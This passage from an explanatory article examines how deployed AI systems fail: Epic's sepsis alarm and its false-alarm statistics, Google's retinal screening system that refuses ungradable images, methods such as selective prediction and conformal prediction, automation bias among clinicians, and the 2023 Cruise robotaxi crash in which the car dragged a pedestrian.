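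MedCity News (2021) misread the AUC of 0.63 as the share of patients the model classified correctly. This common mistake understates the alarm's accuracy here, since the table shows it was right in about 80% of stays. But an alarm that never went off would be right in 93% of stays, so accuracy is useless for judging an alarm for a rare condition.

### Why most alarms for a rare condition are false

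Three quantities determine what share of alarms are right. Let $p$ be the share of patients with the condition, $s$ the sensitivity (the share of those patients for whom the alarm goes off), and $c$ the specificity (the share of the other patients for whom it stays quiet). Then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

At Michigan $s$ was 0.33, $c$ was 0.83 and $p$ was 0.066, so 12% of alarms were right. A better alarm, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, would raise that only to 39%. If that alarm then moved to a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, only 16% of its alarms would be right, although the model would be no worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. That hospital has 49 patients without sepsis for each one with it, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. For half of the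 alarms to be right there, the specificity would have to be about 98%.

The AUC can't show this problem because it compares one patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, however rare sepsis is. To estimate how much work an alarm will cause, a hospital also needs to know its own sepsis rate.

### Why nobody noticed

Staff notice false alarms because they have to deal with them, but a missed patient just has a low score, like the thousands of patients who are well. The model gives a single number with no indication of its uncertainty, unlike the eye-screening system in the next section, which rejects images it cannot read. When a doctor later diagnoses the sepsis, nobody has a reason to check what the score had been. To find the miss rate, someone has to collect every sepsis case, including those without an alarm, and compare the scores with the time of onset. By the time the Michigan team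 published, hospitals had been using the model for up to three years.

Staff could even have got the impression that the alarm worked well. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 stays at the same medical centre and varied which scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were right |
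|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those also before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the first row, the alarm goes off for four out of five septic patients, which is what a nurse would see when comparing alarms with final diagnoses. The last row shows that the alarm was no better than chance before doctors had acted. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. One of the model's inputs was whether the patient was on antibiotics, so its score could go up because a doctor already suspected an infection. Kamran and colleagues think this explains much of the poor result, although the model also had less data early in a stay.

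The doctors were therefore doing most of the detecting, which probably limited the harm. The danger is that staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance, and neither Michigan study measured how often they did. The alerts also caused problems that did not depend on anyone trusting the model. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* describes doctors who ignored the alerts and hospitals that turned them off. False alarms can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

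### Epic's reply

In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes a statement from Epic that called the Michigan set-up hypothetical. Epic said that the researchers had picked a low threshold that would suit a rapid response team, and that a higher one would give ordinary ward staff fewer false alarms. It added that in live use the model would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports further objections that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently, and had not acknowledged two earlier studies of the product.

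The point about the threshold is weak because six was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases that six missed. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The system did flag the 183 patients, but it produced 6,971 alarms in total.

The objection about definitions is stronger. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, says in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, which is of little use to them. The choice of definition affects the score a lot. A 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, which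 also relied on diagnosis codes, found an AUC of 0.83 for the same model.

Epic may well be right that the model needed local calibration. If so, a hospital could not use the figures on Epic's information sheet to predict how the model would perform before calibration, and it would still have to measure performance afterward.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It replaced the regression with a large set of decision trees and adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires both a suspected infection and worsening organ function. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

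The new version is better. In 2025 Currey and Tarabichi tested both versions on about 35,000 emergency department visits and found an AUC of 0.90 for the new one and 0.77 for the old. Wong, Currey and colleagues then followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had each trained the model locally (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To make the sites comparable, they set each site's threshold so that the alarm caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

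| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, which is where the old version had failed.

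MetroHealth had the best AUC of the four, yet a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds differ so much that if Michigan had used Emory's 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. The 60% is itself an overestimate because it leaves out patients who became septic before the model could give a reliable score, which it can't do in the first hour without a blood count. Those patients made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan, so the alarm could have caught only about 42% of the total.

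Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham without showing the scores to clinicians. On the same 198,494 encounters, the AUC varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.85 with the CDC's to 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.94 with the one used for federal quality reporting. At a threshold that caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, the alarm flagged about one patient in five, and 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Half of the cases it caught had at least 3.4 hours' warning.

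*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), reports a less flattering result from three hospitals near Boston that had not trained the model on local data. When the researchers used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alarms for each true one. But clinicians respond to scores as they appear. When the researchers tested, hour by hour, whether a recent high score meant sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for each true one. The difference arises partly because patients without sepsis usually go home within hours, which leaves less time for a false alarm.

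The two groups also disagree about how to handle repeat alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing them, for instance for eight hours after the first alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later ones that were correct. A hospital should therefore test the alarm with its silencing rule switched on.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

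### Whether sepsis alarms help patients

Even an accurate alarm helps only if staff respond to it and their response changes the patient's outcome. Researchers have described thousands of sepsis models, but according to Dutta and colleagues, few studies have shown a clinical benefit. They found one for Epic's model, by Cull and colleagues, which compared patients before and after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model's first version. The odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards.

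A before-and-after study like this can show an improvement even if the alert saves nobody. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients diagnosed with sepsis die. The hospital then looks harder for sepsis and diagnoses another 50 patients with milder cases, two of whom die. Mortality among diagnosed patients falls from 20% to about 15%, although no deaths were prevented. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about the 44%, and also criticize the study's reliance on billing codes.

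Randomised trials are much less prone to this problem because chance decides who gets the alert. Tarabichi and colleagues ran one in an emergency department in 2022 and reported faster antibiotics with a warning system that alerted both a pharmacist and the treating clinician. This is good evidence that an alarm can speed up care when it reaches someone who can act on it, though faster antibiotics don't guarantee fewer deaths. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which Epic's model did not speed up antibiotics. Some sepsis alarms have probably helped patients, but that doesn't show that a given hospital's alarm does.

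### What a hospital should require

The case suggests relying on such a model only if an independent party validates it on the population where it will be used, and repeats the validation after deployment.

The check has to be independent because the developer's figures made the bad version look only modestly worse than the better one. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version and 0.83 to 0.86 for the second. Outside researchers found that the first version performed far below Epic's claim when tested at Michigan, while the second performed roughly as Epic claimed.

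Testing has to be local because the same product performs differently from place to place. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the first version of the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. A test should count missed cases as well as false alarms, and it should use only scores from before treatment began.

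Repeated testing matters because patients and habits change. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites a STAT analysis that found the first version's predictive value dropped significantly over time. The alarm can also distort later tests of its accuracy. If an alarm prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and a false alarm may then count as a true one. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, warn of such feedback loops in machine learning generally. Wong and colleagues (2026) say there is no standard solution, but they checked that the recorded sepsis rate had not changed after the new model arrived. A hospital can do the same check and decide in advance how bad a result would make it switch the alarm off, much as industrial plants set monitoring thresholds.

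### The cost for small hospitals

A large medical centre can do all this with its own analysts and a few months of records. A small hospital has fewer cases and may have no analysts. The study by Dutta and colleagues included two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Together they had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, an average of about nine a month per hospital.

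The number of cases needed to measure a sensitivity $s$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, s(1-s)}{d^2}$$

For a sensitivity of 60% and a margin of five percentage points either way, $n$ is about 370. One of these hospitals would need more than three years to collect that many cases, and by then its patients or the software might have changed. With a year's cases, the margin would be about nine points. That is enough to detect an alarm that catches 33% of cases when it should catch 60%, but not a gradual decline.

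Local training is even less feasible for the small hospitals. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters, which would take one small hospital about 20 years to accumulate.

Waiting also delays any benefit from the alarm. If the second version caught 60% of cases, a small hospital that ran it silently would forgo warnings for five or six septic patients a month, though its doctors would recognise many of those cases in time anyway. A hospital like Michigan's would have lost almost nothing by waiting to use the first version. The nine-hospital study suggested that sepsis models may be most useful where patients are less seriously ill, so the alarm could be especially useful to the hospitals that are least able to test it.

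Small hospitals could pool their cases and have a university or public agency analyze them. Ten similar hospitals would reach 370 cases in four months. The alarm could still perform badly at one hospital even if the pooled result is good, so each hospital should also review its own missed cases, which is manageable at about four a month. Until the pooled result is available, staff should keep screening patients as they did before and should not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that a patient doesn't have sepsis.

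## An eye-screening system that refuses unclear images

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. According to *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, it affects about 30% of people with diabetes and is a leading cause of preventable blindness. The damage is visible in photographs of the back of the eye, which Google has trained a neural network to grade. Unlike Epic's alarm, which gave every patient a score however little data it had, Google's system can label a photograph "ungradable", and the patient then goes to a specialist.

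### The field study in Thailand

Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists when Google brought the system there, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of those people every year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks, according to the article. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, report that specialists usually replied in one to two weeks. Both figures may be right, since nurses held back normal-looking photographs and sent several weeks' worth at once. Google's system could in principle return a result in under ten minutes.

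Over eight months the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics, where they interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. A parallel study measured the system's accuracy on patients who had agreed to take part under medical supervision. The fieldwork covered how screening worked in practice and did not measure whether it saved anyone's sight.

The system refused more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that a blur or a dark area might hide the part of the eye the system needs to analyze. An experienced clinician can often allow for such flaws.

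Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not freely miss work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought the eyes looked healthy, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted. The system also had to upload every image, and at one clinic with a slow connection, staff screened only ten patients in two hours.

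The system failed gracefully in the sense used so far, because nobody got a false all-clear from a photograph it had rejected. But the rejections created a heavy burden, much of which fell on patients. If the ministry had met its target with this system and one patient in five had needed a visit because of a bad photograph, the 200 specialists would each have had about 2,700 such visits a year, or more than ten every working day, in addition to visits from patients in whom the system had found disease.

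The researchers initially sent every patient with a refused image to an ophthalmologist. During the study, they changed the procedure so that eye specialists first reviewed the image and the patient's records to check that the trip was necessary. For those patients, this largely restored the old practice of reading images remotely, which was slower than the new system but much less trouble than a journey.

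*A "Do No Harm" Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* treats the Thai project as a "no-go" case and argues that the tool reduced the quality of care. That seems too harsh, because the study was supervised and the researchers found the problem before wide deployment and changed their protocol. The criticism would be fair if Google had gone straight from laboratory results to a national launch, as the existing rules might have allowed. MIT Technology Review noted that European and US clearance focused on accuracy and did not require evidence that a tool improved patient outcomes.

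### Later studies and deployments

In the parallel accuracy study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, with a retina specialist checking every image as a safeguard. The system caught 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and specificity was nearly identical (95.4% and 95.5%). The system referred 31.5% of patients, for suspected disease, poor eyesight or unreadable images. Retinal Physician reports that the share of images refused in this study ranged from 8% to 39%.

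The most informative study of the system in ordinary use comes from southern India, where it had screened about 600,000 people. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 4,537 patients from 45 sites and had three US ophthalmologists grade one photograph from each patient. The system refused 20.9% of the photographs and the ophthalmologists 13.1%, so on balance the system turned down about eight in every hundred that specialists could have read. Its refusal rate had barely changed since the Thai fieldwork.

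The system rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people. Brant and colleagues suspect the difference comes from cloudiness in the eye and pupils that don't open fully. They also say that Google deliberately set the quality threshold high to give the disease model better pictures, and that each institution could in principle set its own.

The system missed very little in the photographs it graded. It underrated four cases of severe disease, but called all four moderate, which was enough for a referral. It therefore missed no referrals among roughly 140 severe cases, which puts the true miss rate below about 2% by the same statistical rule that applies to failure-free test hours. Sight-threatening disease is a broader category that also includes swelling at the centre of the retina. The system failed to refer 3.7% of patients in this category, and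 these were its silent failures. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because the sample left out photographs on which the three graders could not agree, and those were probably the difficult ones. Several of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily, though few developers of medical software have published anything comparable.

The Indian sites also had an easier fallback than sending the patient to another clinic. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye, and if all of them failed, they used drops to widen the pupils. They referred the patient if the system still could not grade one or both eyes. These referrals are less wasteful than the Thai nurses assumed. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites research in which half of the patients with ungradable images had significant eye disease. The share was probably lower in Thailand,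 where bad lighting spoiled many pictures of healthy eyes.

Google's results don't carry over to other companies' products. Researchers in London tested eight systems with European clearance on 201,438 routine screening visits. All eight caught at least 95.8% of the most advanced cases, about as many as the first-line human graders, who caught 96.4%. But they also flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible disease, depending on the system. Retinal Physician calculates that the best system would spare human graders 77% of England's screening visits and the worst only 26%. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* found sensitivities between 59.7% and 97.7% in Indian public clinics.

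Waiting for a better system can also harm patients. Brant and colleagues note that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease, the most advanced stage, go blind within five years. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, everyone offered an on-the-spot AI reading completed the eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist as usual. Worth (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Could Boost Eye Care in Low-Income Countries* that Google licensed its model in October 2024 to two companies in India and one in Thailand, on condition that they provide six million free screenings over ten years.

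### Measuring a system that can decline

An error rate alone cannot describe such a system, because it leaves out the refusals. Researchers call this approach selective prediction. The model makes a prediction, a second function scores how far to trust it, and the system releases the prediction only if the score meets a threshold. Otherwise, the system abstains. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes deferring these cases to a human expert, a more powerful model or further data collection.

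Two numbers describe the result at a given threshold $\tau$. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and the selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{\text{cases answered}}{\text{all cases}}\qquad \text{selective error}(\tau)=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{cases answered}}$$

Take an invented clinic with 1,000 photographs. At its usual threshold the system answers 800 of them and gets 8 wrong, so it has a selective error of 1% at 80% coverage, and 200 patients need a referral because of a refusal. Other thresholds might give the following:

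| Threshold | Answered | Wrong answers | Selective error | Refused and referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 0 |
| Low | 950 | 38 | 4.0% | 50 |
| Usual | 800 | 8 | 1.0% | 200 |
| High | 600 | 2 | 0.3% | 400 |

As the threshold rises, preventing each further error takes more referrals. The first 50 referrals prevent 22 errors, or about one for every two patients sent. Moving from the low threshold to the usual one takes five more referrals per error prevented, and moving from there to the high one takes 33. If a missed case does as much harm as 20 unnecessary trips, the clinic should stop at the usual threshold. A clinic might choose a lower threshold if its patients live a day's journey from the specialist, or a higher one if the specialist is down the corridor.

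The risk-coverage curve plots selective error against coverage for all thresholds. Researchers often summarise it by the area underneath, as *Post-Abstention* (2023) explains. The area is useful for comparing methods but of little use to a clinic, which works at one threshold and needs the selective error and coverage at that threshold.

It also helps to ask whether the system refuses the photographs it would otherwise get wrong. If the invented system refused 200 photographs at random, it would get about 48 of the remaining 800 wrong (6%), instead of 8. A perfect selector would refuse all 60 that the system would get wrong, leaving no errors among its answers. A buyer can ask for this comparison, but it is possible only if somebody has graded the refused photographs too.

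These formulas don't show that refusals in Google's system come from a separate model that checks whether the photograph is good enough, rather than from the disease model's own uncertainty. This protects against blur and darkness, but a sharp photograph of an eye condition the disease model has never seen could pass the quality check and get a confident wrong grade. Catching that case requires a confidence score that is reliably low when the grade is likely to be wrong.

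### Calibration and conformal prediction

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. The usual summary sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 500 answers with 99% confidence and gets 96% of them right, and another 500 with 80% confidence and gets 84% right. The gaps are 3 and 4 points, so the calibration error is 3.5 points. Both gaps count the same way in the formula, but only the first is dangerous, because there the model is wrong four times as often as its confidence implies.

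A model can be well calibrated and still have confidence scores that are useless for choosing which photographs to refuse. If it is right on 94% of photographs and reports 94% confidence on every one, its calibration error is zero, but its scores don't separate wrong answers from right ones. Selective refusal requires a ranking in which wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how far real systems fall short of a perfect ranking. They found that the standard fix for calibration, which rescales the confidence scores after training, does little to close the gap because it rarely changes their order. A vendor's claim that its model is "well calibrated" therefore doesn't establish that the model's scores can be used to decide which photographs to refuse.

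Conformal prediction takes a different route. It replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The developer needs $n$ labelled examples that the model did not train on. For each, the developer computes how badly the model did, for instance

$$s_i = 1-\hat p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\hat p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label. To guarantee 90%, the developer sorts the scores and takes the one in position $0.9\,(n+1)$, rounded up, as the cut-off $q$. For a new case, the set contains every label with $1-\hat p \le q$.

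Suppose there are 99 calibration photographs and the 90th-smallest score is 0.70. Every label with a probability of at least 0.30 then goes into the set. If the model gives a new photograph probabilities of 0.55 for "healthy", 0.35 for "moderate" and 0.10 for "severe", the set is {healthy, moderate}, and a cautious clinic would refer the patient because the set contains more than one label. If the probabilities are 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02, the set contains only "healthy" and the system can answer.

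The guarantee is attractive because it holds for any model, including a badly calibrated one. A poor model just produces larger sets. However, the 90% is an average over all patients. If two thirds of them are young and the sets contain the correct answer for 95% of those, the guarantee still holds when the sets contain it for only 80% of the older third. The guarantee also does not apply to the answered cases alone. Among 1,000 photographs, it allows 100 failures, and if all of them fell among 800 single-answer cases, the selective error would be 12.5%. A screening programme would have to demand a much stricter level or use a variant that directly controls errors among the answered cases.

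The proof also assumes that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no difference to their statistics. They are exchangeable if they are all random samples from the same clinic in the same period. A new camera, a different region or an ageing population breaks the assumption.

### Whether confidence survives unfamiliar data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested several methods of estimating confidence on data increasingly different from the training data, for example by blurring photographs or adding noise in five steps. Both accuracy and calibration got worse for every method. Performance on familiar data did not predict performance on shifted data, and simple rescaling of the confidence scores, which worked well at first, fell behind as the shift grew. Averaging the answers of several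 separately trained networks held up best.

Minderer and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that some newer networks were better calibrated than their predecessors and that their calibration held up better on shifted images. The early results therefore overstate how badly a current model would do, but they are not obsolete. Rabanser and Papernot still list distribution shift as a separate source of failure in abstention, one that needs its own remedy in training.

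Conformal prediction has been repaired in similar ways. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) showed that giving the calibration examples different weights restores the guarantee if the developer knows how the mix of cases has changed. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei et al., 2025) extends the guarantee to unknown shifts up to a stated size, but produces larger sets. The stated size resembles the $\epsilon$ in the tests of image recognition and has the same weakness, since a clinic can't use the method to find out how big its shift will be. None of these methods should reassure anyone who faces an opponent, because the attack on the photograph of Healy Hall raised the model's confidence.

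*Diagnostic accuracy and clinical performance of deep learning models*, a meta-analysis from July 2026, reports high sensitivity for eye screening, but most of the models it covers had neither approval from a major regulator nor rigorous clinical validation before marketing. A buyer of such a model would have to test on site whether its confidence is reliable.

One advantage of a crude quality check is that clinics can measure its refusal rate without knowing the right answers. If refusals jump from 10% to 35%, staff can tell the same day that something has changed, whereas the missed sepsis cases at Michigan produced no such signal. Many of the shifts that matter in screening would raise the refusal rate. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a drop of about 20% in usable images when staff use handheld cameras without widening the pupils.

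### The people who take over

All this assumes that the specialist who reviews refused photographs is good at the job. The specialist gets each one without an answer from the system, so there is nothing to defer to. The risk of deferring to the system is greater when people check answers it did give.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how much a wrong suggestion can sway radiologists. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested category, which the researchers had chosen themselves but presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

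| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced participants got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment was small, and choosing a neighbouring category is less serious than missing a cancer. However, a system that is wrong in 12 out of 40 cases should arouse suspicion, and users of a product that errs once in a hundred cases would get far less practice at catching its mistakes.

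Automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice against the evidence, is not limited to radiology. *“AI will cure cancer” misunderstands both AI and medicine* (2024) cites a review of 74 studies that found it across a range of fields. Training may not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) report giving physicians in Pakistan 20 hours of instruction in using AI and then a set of written cases. Physicians who saw advice with planted errors in half of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who saw sound advice.

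A slower danger is that doctors lose skill, which affects the refused cases too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was observational and covered three months on either side, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, it happened quickly. An eye specialist who for years sees only the photographs a machine could not read might become worse at reading ordinary ones, though nobody seems to have measured this.

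The best evidence on the other side also comes from breast screening, the field of Dratsch's experiment. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which an AI system rated the risk first. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious spots marked. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with the system and 5.0 without, almost the same rate of false alarms, and 44% less reading. Follow-up results in 2026 suggested that the extra cancers were not just harmless ones, since slightly fewer women in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). That difference could be chance, but the results are good evidence that the system had not made screening worse.

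The trial and the experiment are compatible because, although each piece of wrong advice does a lot of damage, the total depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a radiologist working alone would get 70% of the categories right (an invented figure) and otherwise behaves like the people in Dratsch's study. Advice then improves a very experienced reader's average if it is right more than about 67% of the time, and an inexperienced reader's if it is right more than 84% of the time. A good system in familiar conditions easily exceeds both thresholds. But distribution shift makes the advice less accurate, and the readers who depend on it most are the first to do worse than they would have done alone.

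Results across many tasks are less encouraging than the Swedish trial. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The pairs tended to gain when the people were better than the AI on their own, presumably because they could tell when to overrule it. The Swedish trial also used its system largely to decide how much attention radiologists gave each image, which leaves them more of the judgement than a suggested answer does.

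English researchers have tested a partial solution for eye screening, in which human graders examine every photograph the software flags and a random 10% of those it passes as healthy. If the software performed as it did in India, where about five in every 1,000 patients it cleared had sight-threatening disease, a programme that cleared 10,000 people would find around five missed cases among the 1,000 it checked. That would be enough to notice a large rise in missed cases within a year or so. The checks would also keep the graders in practice on ordinary eyes, provided that they see these photographs mixed in with the rest and without the software's answer.

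## Driverless taxis and what happens when they stop

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over when its software cannot handle a situation. It usually stops, sometimes after pulling over, and contacts a remote worker. This fallback failed in San Francisco in 2023, when a car pulled over although it should have stayed where it was. It failed again in 2025, when cars across the city stood still in roads they should have cleared.

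### The operating domain and the minimal risk condition

Each company runs its taxis within an operating domain, the conditions for which it designed and tested them. The domain might cover certain districts, speeds up to a limit and any weather short of dense fog. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, publishes a description of each company's domain. Staying inside the domain reduces distribution shift, because the cars don't go where nobody has tested them. But conditions can also change around a car, for example when a power cut turns off the traffic lights at a familiar junction.

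If a trip cannot continue, the car has to reach a "minimal risk condition". SAE International, the engineering society whose terms the industry uses, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that SAE's document excludes safety from its scope.

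Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, graded its cars' malfunctions on five levels by how well the car could still drive. At the two mildest levels, the car could at least finish its trip. At the third, it pulled over. At the fourth, it slowed gradually while avoiding places like junctions, and at the fifth, it braked quickly and stopped in its lane. This scheme suits faults that the car's monitors can detect, such as a dead camera, but the car had no such fault on the night of Cruise's worst crash.

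### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car without passengers and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her. The times below come from Koopman's reconstruction and from an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

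| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Its monitors detect wheel slip and it begins to stop |
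| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The software registered the collision but misclassified it as a side impact, because just before impact the laser sensors that supply the collision detector detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to respond less drastically to a side impact by stopping in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and should have stopped there, but an error in its map misplaced the lane's edge.

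Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have prevented the dragging. The car had lost track of her by then, but the collision software treats every object that isn't a vehicle as a possible person, so the label didn't affect its response. The design failed because it assumed that the car would have enough information after a collision to choose safely, without help, whether to stay or move. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

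Koopman thinks the car should have waited for remote staff. They connected to it within about five seconds, but it was already moving by then. He suggests that Cruise may have designed it to clear the road quickly because the public had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. A check unrelated to pedestrians limited the injury. The woman's legs were resisting one wheel, so it turned out of step with the others, and the car treated this as a malfunction. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

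It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent's summary states that the collision may have been unavoidable, but Koopman cites a page of the same analysis that says braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented it. Stopping from 18.4 mph in 21.5 feet requires a deceleration of about 0.5 g if the brakes act at once, and about 0.7 g if they act 0.2 seconds later. A car can do that on a dry road, so Koopman's reading is plausible, though it leaves the software almost no time to react.

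Cruise then handled the aftermath so badly that it lost its permits. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day, but nobody pointed it out to them. Cruise relied on a video to show what had happened, and in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The investigators found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead them. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its whole driverless fleet. It recalled the software in 950 cars and wrote an update that it said would have kept the car stationary.

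The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, later fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. NHTSA said it discovered the omission when it watched a video it had requested. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. NHTSA closed the investigation the following month because no Cruise software remained on public roads (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

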